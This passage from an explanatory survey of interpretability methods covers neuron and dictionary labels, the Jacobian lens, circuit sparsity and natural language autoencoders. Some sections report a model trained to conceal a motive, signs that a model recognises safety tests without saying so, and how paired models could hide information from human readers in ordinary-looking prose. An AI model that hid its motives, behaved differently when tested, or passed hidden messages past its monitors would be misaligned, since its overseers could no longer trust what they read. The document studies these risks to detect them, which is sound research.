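Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for the effect in the weights. They treat an entry as a pair. The encoder weights w determine what it reads from the activations, and the decoder direction a is what it writes back. Both can be compared with the model's vocabulary:

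- The input score of a token is w · e, where e is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. A high score means that the token tends to activate the entry.
- The output score is a · u, after the model's usual rescaling of a, where u is the list of weights that the model uses to score the token as its next word. A high score means that the entry makes the token more likely.

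Neither requires example texts or a second language model. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, one entry had its highest output scores for words such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Another had its highest scores for tokens that begin with "ex", a spelling pattern rather than a topic.

Liu and Deng counted an entry's output as clear, or "semantic", if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the entries in two Gemma-2 models had a clear output, though that share depends on the thresholds chosen. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers had many entries with a clear input but almost none with a clear output, and late layers showed the reverse. A label based on the texts that activate a late-layer entry may therefore miss the words that the entry promotes.

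To check the output scores, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic entries in each layer they tested and measured how much the score of each entry's top token changed. In 88–100% of cases, the change was larger than for a non-semantic entry of matching size, with medians of 0.8 to 7.1 compared with 0.02 to 0.13. A difference was likely because the method had chosen the semantic entries for pointing towards particular tokens, but the test confirms that the difference persists through the later layers. The test used the text on which each entry was most active, where the effect should be easiest to see.

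Two entries can also have different triggers but similar effects. Zhang and Wang found one entry in a Pythia model that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". One was active 316 times and the other 57, but they were active together only 7 times. When the researchers added each entry's direction in 18 prompts where neither was naturally active, both usually made the word "aim" more likely, and their overall effects were very similar. Labels based on activations would make the two entries look unrelated.

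Most entries have no clear list of output tokens, and some may affect only which earlier words the model attends to. A non-specialist can't interpret these entries from their output scores.

### What a reader can infer from a label

When the entry labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is strongly active, the text or picture very probably concerns the bridge, but weak activity may indicate another landmark. An inactive entry doesn't rule out the bridge, because nobody has measured how often the entry fails to activate for it.

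An ordinary automatic label deserves less trust because it is a guess from a few examples that activate the feature strongly. A dictionary's labels can score well on average even if a particular label is wrong. A label such as "references to coffee" is therefore a reason to look at more texts, including some about coffins, to check whether the feature responds to the spelling rather than the meaning.

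Labels that name human motives need particular care. Sonnet's dictionaries have entries for betrayal, the desire to seize power and "biding time". A model trained on thousands of novels would need to represent all of these to follow a plot. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them. They also found that asking the model about itself activated entries related to dangerous AI, emotions and ghosts. They suggest an innocent explanation, which is that a model may use an entry for harmful AI when it explains that it was trained to be harmless. Someone who saw only the label and the activation could easily think the model was admitting to being dangerous.

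A public list of labels could prevent many such mistakes by showing weak and medium examples next to the strong ones, how often each entry is active, and what happens when a researcher switches it off. For example, few people would trust the label "climate change" if they could see that the entry was active on 97% of all tokens.

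## A Llama neuron that adds the word "John": explaining a feature by its effect

The labels on dictionary entries mostly describe which texts activate an entry, but for some features the effect is much easier to describe than the trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The neuron, called L28 n2760 (neuron 2,760 in layer 28), pushes the model towards writing "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel.

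*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already published a description of what triggers each neuron in the model. A fairly small language model, trained for the task, wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automatic measures. The description of this neuron, L28 n2760, does not include the word "John". Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to both hacking tools and scripture would probably call it polysemantic, even though it adds "John" in both cases.

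### Two sums multiplied together

The neurons in the earlier examples computed one weighted sum and passed it through a ReLU. Llama and many other current language models use gated neurons instead, in a design known as SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs x, the "gate" g · x and the "up" value u · x, and multiplies them after bending the first:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

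SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and never lower than about −0.28. If the gate sum is strongly negative, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron's activation is usually close to zero. If the gate is open, the activation takes the sign of the up value, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

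The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The output vector w is a fixed list of numbers that training has set, and it is the same for every text. With invented numbers, L28 n2760 might work like this:

| Text | Gate sum | Up value | Activation | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password tool | 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| Gospel author | 2 | −3 | −5.3 | −5.3w |
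| Weather report | −4 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.2w |

The signs match what Shone and Dunlap found. When the gate is open, this neuron's activations are always negative, so the vector that promotes "John" is −w.

The activation is non-linear in the inputs. Suppose an extra word raises the up value by 1 and leaves the gate unchanged. The activation then rises by 2.9 for the password tool and by 1.8 for the Gospel, which weakens the push towards "John" in both cases, but it falls by 0.07 for the weather report.

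One gated neuron can detect the lender's mismatch, which took two ReLU neurons. Suppose seasonal income or repayments count as +1 and regular ones as −1, with income as the gate and repayments as the up value. The activation is then positive (0.73 or 0.27) when the two match and negative (−0.73 or −0.27) when they don't.

The neuron's output is far simpler. Whatever combination of words activates the neuron, it can only add more or less of w, or of −w. To understand its direct contribution, a reader needs to know what those two vectors mean. Its later effects are harder to predict because the following layers are also non-linear, so the same addition may matter a lot in one text and hardly at all in another.

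### Reading a vector as words

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, w is a list of 4,096 numbers that a reader can't interpret by looking at them. Liu and Deng interpreted such vectors by comparing them with the model's vocabulary, without passing them through the layers in between. Shone and Dunlap use a newer method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), from the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

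The lens goes through the model's vocabulary and, as Punto Informatico's *Claude sviluppa uno spazio di lavoro simile al cervello umano* explains, computes the average effect that an internal activation would have on the chance of each word appearing later in the text. In simplified form:

J-lens score of a word = average over many texts of (∇s · w)

Here s is the model's score for the word at a later point, and the gradient ∇s lists how quickly that score rises with each number in the residual stream where w is added. A Jacobian is a table of such gradients. TCAV uses the same kind of product, ∇s · w, for medical signs. TCAV counts how often the product is positive, while the J-lens averages its value, so a tiny effect gets a tiny score even if it is consistent.

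Because the J-lens averages over texts, a low J-lens score doesn't prove that a neuron has no influence on a word. If a neuron's output raises the score of "John" at a rate of 0.4 in one text out of ten and has no effect in the others, the average is 0.04. If it raises the score in half of the texts and lowers it equally in the rest, the average is zero.

The best evidence for the lens comes from interventions on Claude. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, Anthropic replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. A single swap from "France" to "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. So the patterns the lens finds affect the answers Claude derives from them.

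These patterns don't account for everything the model does, though. When the researchers suppressed them in a test on a Spanish passage, Claude kept writing fluent Spanish, but it called the language French and attributed the text to Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Much of what produces grammatical sentences seems to happen elsewhere, and the lens may have no good words for a neuron involved in it. Claude also still answered simple factual questions, which slightly weakens the case for using the lens to explain how models recall facts. The reading of L28 n2760 is safer than most, because only a few layers follow it that could change what it adds.

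### Three objections to single neurons

Shone and Dunlap use the lens to re-examine three reasons researchers gave for abandoning neurons in favour of learned dictionaries. First, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Second, a concept's representation can change between layers, so a label for one layer may be useless in another. Third, facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tested their answers to these objections by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to a different layer.

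On the first objection, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. L28 n2760 doesn't count as such a case, because it makes only one contribution even though it has two unrelated triggers. A neuron would count if its output promoted both "John" and "volcano", for example. It would then add some "volcano" to every answer about the Gospel, and other neurons would have to cancel it out. Superposition would lead us to expect a lot of this mixing, so the low rate is evidence against a strong version of it, provided that the lens can detect both concepts in a mixture.

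Judging a neuron by its effect also makes some neurons look simpler than they are. Suppose a neuron promotes the word "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans. Its effect is one word, but most people would say the neuron has two meanings. "John" is a milder case, since the password cracker and the evangelist share only a name. An auditor trying to remove what the model has learned about password cracking might switch this neuron off, which would also make the model worse at predicting text about the New Testament.

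The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so an early layer's contribution is still available to later layers. If the finding holds up, it would make the network much easier to interpret, since people could use one vocabulary for most of it instead of a new one for every layer.

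Third, Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they report that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For the Gospel question, some neurons might promote "apostle" or "Bible" and others "John". An explanation would then be a list of understandable contributions, which is much better than a code in which no single part makes sense.

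However, "related to the fact" is a weak requirement, because a list of neurons about apostles and the Bible would be just as relevant to a question about the Gospel of Luke. In a harder test, someone would have to predict from the list alone which name the model will give, and which wrong name it will give if certain neurons are switched off.

In the companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test the neurons on practical tasks. They report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is consistent with the vectors having stable effects.

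### Grouping a neuron's uses

Another way to deal with several triggers is to sort a neuron's activations into groups and describe each group. Tigges and colleagues did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. They first checked how many activations they needed to explain by removing the weakest 92.2% of those in the selectively used part of the network on every pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

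The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower probabilities mean a higher loss. If the loss starts at 2, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token falls by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top 3% or bottom 3% of their range, so a researcher can concentrate on a small share of the texts.

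For the strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons had activated the neuron and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

*NeuronScope* (2026) also looks for separate uses, because a single description of a neuron with several uses tends to be vague. One language model proposes explanations from texts that strongly activate the neuron. Others break these into simple parts, group the parts by meaning, and revise the wording after checking it against real activations. The groups therefore depend on similarity as judged by a language model, whereas Tigges and colleagues group by circuit. The two methods could easily give different results for L28 n2760. Its two uses have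 unrelated topics and probably different earlier neurons behind them, but they may share most of the later ones. Whether grouping by circuit gives one mode or two depends on how much weight the method gives to the earlier and later neurons.

A method for finding groups will usually find some, even where they mean very little, so Tigges and colleagues included baselines that use random directions instead of neurons. A random direction mixes many neurons arbitrarily, so it should have more modes, and they should be harder to describe. Otherwise, the clear results for neurons would be a product of the method, much as good label scores turned out to be possible even for networks with random weights. Beating this weak baseline shows that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't show whether they are better units than the entries of a good dictionary.

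### Four tests of a description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A separate judge model then used the descriptions in four tests.

In detection, the judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy contrast, as the coffee and coffin example showed. Mode classification is harder because the judge has to tell a neuron's different uses apart.

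Simulation tests whether a description can stand in for the neuron. Switching the neuron off damages the model's predictions. The judge predicts the neuron's activation at each token from the description, and the researchers measure how much of the damage those predicted activations undo. When the test was restricted to strong activations, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. So if switching a neuron off did 100 units of damage and 80 could be undone, the predicted activations would undo about 58. This is a much better test than a correlation because it gives most weight to the errors that most affect the model's predictions.

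For input synthesis, the model wrote new text to activate the neuron. The resulting texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This resembles feature visualisation, except that it produces text, which most people can read without training. A seriously wrong description seems unlikely to lead to such extreme activations. An incomplete description could still pass this test, because a text full of references to Colorado would strongly activate that neuron whether or not the description included tornadoes.

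### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The 90% estimate in Cammarata's essay came from earlier, rougher work on another open model, Qwen3-32B. In these "preliminary audits", about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles separately makes sense for gated neurons, because a strongly negative activation adds −w, which can mean something quite different from w. But the percentage of poles with one job overstates how many neurons have a single job. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and even these may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

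Cammarata acknowledges that the automatic tool used for the audits had faults. It examined only the text before the point where a neuron was active. For a neuron about the Titanic, it therefore listed several "unrelated jobs", many of which turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". An audit that also examined the neurons' outputs might have found this simpler description of the neuron's use.

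The tool's faults may have made the neurons look messier than they are, but counting only strong activations makes them look cleaner. When Cammarata did this for the sets he had examined more closely, he put the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though he describes these samples as relatively small. Weaker activations include more loosely related material. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Most readers would accept these as related, but they might be less sure about the Titanic neuron's weak responses to steam engines and other technology of the period.

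### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

Good descriptions of single neurons are most useful if a model's behaviour depends on a manageable number of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B relies on for subject-verb agreement. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". In harder versions, another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

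They ranked the neurons by an attribution score, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activation. Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit kept − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit and keeps the rest. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can produce the behavior by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't produce the behavior without it. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 0 with everything averaged, 4.9 with only the circuit kept and 0.2 with only the circuit averaged. Faithfulness is then 0.98 and completeness is 0.04.

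About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be lower. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. The circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and they didn't require training a second network or including its reconstruction errors.

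Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries partly because researchers had used the layer's outputs when they should have used the neurons' activations. Each number in a layer's output is a sum over all its neurons. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.3, 0.4) adds (1.0, −0.6, 0.8) to the layer's output. Preserving that neuron's effect takes three output numbers but only one activation. On the grammar task, using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

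The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method. Integrated Gradients is noisy in deep networks, so they used RelP, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. A gated neuron needs an extra rule because it multiplies two quantities. For the password tool in the table, SiLU of the gate is 2.86 and the up value is −2, so their product is −5.72. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole activation, so a simple method would credit each with −5.72 and count the activation twice. RelP halves the credit, giving each factor −2.86. The equal split is a convention, but it does no harm here because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

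They also traced a task with an intermediate step, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as getting from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. A non-specialist could easily follow this kind of explanation, since its parts correspond to steps a person would take.

The grammar circuit is less encouraging. Choosing between "is" and "are" is one of the simplest things a language model does, and these were short sentences built from four templates. Even with two hundred correct labels, a reader would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Someone would have to sort the neurons into a few groups with clear roles, then test the description of each group.

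### Weak activations and unusual texts

All these studies concentrate on strong activations, and the main argument for doing so is that loss rose only slightly when Tigges and colleagues removed the weak ones. They removed all the weak activations at once, so the result also accounts for many small contributions adding up. But a small average rise can hide large failures on a few tokens. A rise in loss from 2 to 2.058 could mean either that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that 99% of tokens were unaffected while the correct token became about 330 times less likely in the remaining 1%.

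The damage may be uneven. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. These are presumably the small positive values that arise when both of a gated neuron's sums are negative, as in the weather report. If reasoning depends on these values, a description based only on the strongest activations would leave out something important.

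The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of threshold. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied how neurons in a small programming model respond to elements of the Python language, such as the "for" that begins a loop. For each neuron he computed

response = average of z for "for" in a loop − average of z for "for" used in other ways

where z is the activation measured in units of the neuron's ordinary spread. He generated the programs at random, with the surrounding code as varied as in real programs, and did this twice to see how much the results changed by chance. Altering the mix of surrounding code then changed them by a median of 2.34 times as much as chance did. A cruder definition of "ordinary" even changed which neurons came out as the relevant ones. So a list of the neurons responsible for a concept is incomplete without a description of the texts behind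 it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar point about Goodfire's results and proposes harder material: nonsense, patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself, system prompts, and text designed to make a model misbehave. These are the situations in which people most need an explanation, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary web pages might behave quite differently in them.

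The same post suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. By this standard, L28 n2760 doesn't help us understand the Gospel question, because anyone who knows the answer would expect "John" anyway. The neuron would be more useful to know about if the model wrongly named John as the author of the third Gospel. A researcher could then check whether the neuron had pushed the model towards that answer, switch it off, and see whether the model said "Luke" instead.

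## A planned rhyme put into plain English: models that describe activations

The J-lens turns a neuron's output into a list of words, and the reader has to work out what they have in common. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and tried it on a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that a smaller Claude model represents possible rhymes at the end of the first line, before it starts the second.

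The NLA produced five short paragraphs from the activation at that line break. They describe silly verse about an animal and repeatedly mention a rabbit, although the word has not yet appeared in the poem. They also quote a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can read this text without training, but a reader needs some way to tell accurate details, like the rabbit, from invented ones, like the jacket.

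### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go, and writes an explanation. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, that should match the original activation, h. An NLA explanation describes one activation at one token, whereas a label for a dictionary entry summarises many texts.

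Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore added a first stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this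 starting style. This makes the explanations readable, but they also reflect Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what another model might be keeping track of.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (½, ½), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.9) for the second, the squared error is 0.1 each time, and the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

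The first stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8, so even a good explanation leaves out 20–40% of the variance.

### Asking a model about an activation

Researchers had already tried to get language models to describe activations. With Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, they insert an activation into a model's prompt and ask the model what the activation represents, with no extra training. LatentQA trains the model to answer questions about inserted activations in cases where the researchers know the answer, such as when the activation comes from a conversation in which the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in late 2025, add a training stage in which the model learns to reproduce nearby text from an activation.

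*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on texts of up to 64 tokens. Each method received one activation from Llama-3.1-8B and answered one question about the text's main idea and one about a detail. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Main idea | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SelfIE | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
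| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Training clearly helps. The result in the last row is less certain, because the model that judged the answers also supplied that method's training rewards. The method writes a guess at the original text, and a separate model answers from the guess. This lets a reader see where an error arose, though in 28% of the guesses at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. The comparison did not include NLAs.

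The model can also use the question to guess an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and asked one why an assistant had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks. It confidently invented a reason involving memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected statement in its explanation is stronger evidence than the same statement in reply to a leading question.

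*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Millicent Li and colleagues showed that a model can pass the existing tests for this whole family of methods by reading only the conversation, without any activations. They also showed that these methods often report what the describing model knows rather than what the other model knows. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles could recover secrets that had been trained into a model but did not appear in its conversations.

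*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model. The researchers fed in a plain white image, added the direction of one sparse-autoencoder entry to the image network's activations, and asked the language model to describe the image. Since the image is blank, the description should come mainly from the added direction.

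This avoids a common mistake in labels based on the most strongly activating photographs. One entry was labeled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its photographs, but its blank-image description was of intertwining branches with small, dark berries. The photographs apparently contained birds because birds sit on branches. Ferrando and colleagues found many similar cases among the 300 entries where the blank-image description had the largest advantage in matching the active part of the picture.

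Overall, though, the blank image gave worse labels. The researchers generated new pictures from each label and checked whether they activated the entry more than random photographs did. For the vision-language model Gemma 3, the new pictures did so 68% of the time with labels from the blank image and 72–79% with labels from top photographs. Adding the direction while the model processed the top photographs worked best, at 79–84%. This would be interesting to try on the neuron for cats, cars and perhaps V shapes, but InceptionV1 has no language model attached.

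### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether people or models could use the explanations to recover facts that the activations probably contained, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. Across five tests and three Claude models, the results improved as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. Opus 4.6's score on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86% during the main training, so most of its accuracy came from the earlier training on imitating summaries. The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they aren't evidence that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

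Interventions provide better evidence. In the explanation of the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and took the difference, Δ. Then they added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. When it was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". Only about half of the attempts worked, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

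The added direction might just promote the word "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit named no particular answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations to describe even numbers as penalised rather than rewarded, and added the resulting direction at a single token. Odd answers then became much more common. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public service.

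In the most convincing example, the explanations led to a discovery that people could check without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

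Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that researchers had trained to conceal a motive. Automated auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

### A white jacket and a royal chronicle

The white jacket is one of several false claims in the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations and compare them with the original text. They describe the rate of false claims as substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training.

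Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text in this way. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

The researchers therefore recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other means. This is sensible, but a theme's recurrence doesn't independently confirm it. Neighbouring activations have much in common, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake.

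The reconstructor does little to help find the errors. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the results were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

A study by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, suggests that the training objective may do little to reward plausibility. They trained two NLAs for the open model Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their first-stage examples, which were plausible for the first NLA and deliberately implausible for the second. The final FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA had started at 21%, so further training made its claims less plausible while improving its reconstructions. Denamganaï notes that the judge's reliability is an open question, and the low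 percentages may partly reflect a harsh judge, but the FVEs don't depend on the judge.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report extensions that reduce false claims and let an NLA use activations from several layers and tokens. They found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that longer training could worsen some auditing results.

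### Picking out a state without explaining it

Even an explanation with no false claims about the text may be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction cannot detect this error. In their example, an explanation has two parts: the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and the second characterises it, which is what most readers want, but the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation without the second part.

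With invented numbers, suppose the activation is (1, 0):

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "sorry" | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.100 |
| The same, and the model is softening bad news | (0.92, 0.28) | 0.085 |
| The same, and the model is estimating the reader's social class | (0.91, 0.29) | 0.092 |

The false explanation in the last row scores better than the shorter, true one in the first row because its extra words happen to improve the reconstruction. The score doesn't measure whether those words are true.

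Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the model's answers, which could be taken as evidence that words about purpose matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction. But they point out that the intervention tested the explanation, and that a misleading word could have had just as high a reconstruction score if it led to the same activation. In their more cautious reading, the added direction may act like an instruction that even numbers are penalised, which would not prove that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

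Their argument matters most where no independent check exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised a safety test without saying so. These signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference. But Šekrst and Geld note that a state that tracked only artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a test would change in the same way, so the evidence does not show that the model believes it is being tested.

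Denamganaï tested a simpler version of the problem on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test treated the NLA's explanation of an activation as true and compared it with other explanations. The reconstructor turned each explanation into an activation, and the test checked which was closer to the real one. The NLA's explanation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Guessing would give 50%, which is within the 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%.

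The geometry explains the weak result. In this NLA, the reconstruction already misses the true activation by an angle of about 22°. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error would be

arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

Such a small increase is hard to distinguish from other variation. On average, a false claim increased the error by 0.06°, while a light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78°, so the score penalised rewording more than falsehood.

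The test used 35 conversations for the single-claim comparison and treated the NLA's own explanations as true, although they may contain made-up claims. It covered only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it. Claims about the model's plans might be easier or harder to tell apart. The reconstructor also had an advantage no human reader would have, because the test compared its output with the real activation.

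As a remedy, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the clause about what the activation does and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, which should be marked as unverified. If it does, the difference between the two reconstructions can be used to steer the model, as in the rabbit example, and the clause can be judged by whether it predicts the result. Denamganaï proposes changing the training so that it also rewards explanations that separate true accounts from false ones.

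### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code. The code would be obvious if the text were gibberish, as in the early runs, but the text could also look like ordinary English and hide information from human readers in its choice of synonyms or the order of its paragraphs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations carried a hidden code in their exact wording by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. If they did, these changes should have made the reconstructions much worse. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. They found little evidence of a code, though they think one would probably emerge under strong enough training pressure.

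Denamganaï expected to find a code in the Qwen NLA but mostly did not. When another model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from an unrelated explanation. Shuffling all the words moved it 15.2%, but shuffling also destroys ordinary grammar. About 5% of the rewordings moved it more than 25%, and these could not be picked out by reading them.

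These tests look for a code in the wording, but a code could also lie in the content. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned a white jacket whenever a text was informal, and the reconstructor learned what the jacket meant. A French translation would still mention the jacket, so the test would miss the code. There is some reason to take this seriously. Removing contradictory claims from explanations substantially reduced the FVE, so claims that cannot all be true were helping the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that removing any text removes information, and that this is not clear evidence of a code. That is fair, but the NLA that Zhang and Turner started on implausible examples shows that mostly implausible claims can carry nearly as much information about an activation as somewhat more plausible ones.

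### Prose and heat maps

A heat map highlights parts of an image or text but leaves the viewer to work out the reason. An NLA explanation gives a reason, often in terms of beliefs and intentions. It is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, because training keeps the verbalizer's writing fluent. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat such an explanation as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

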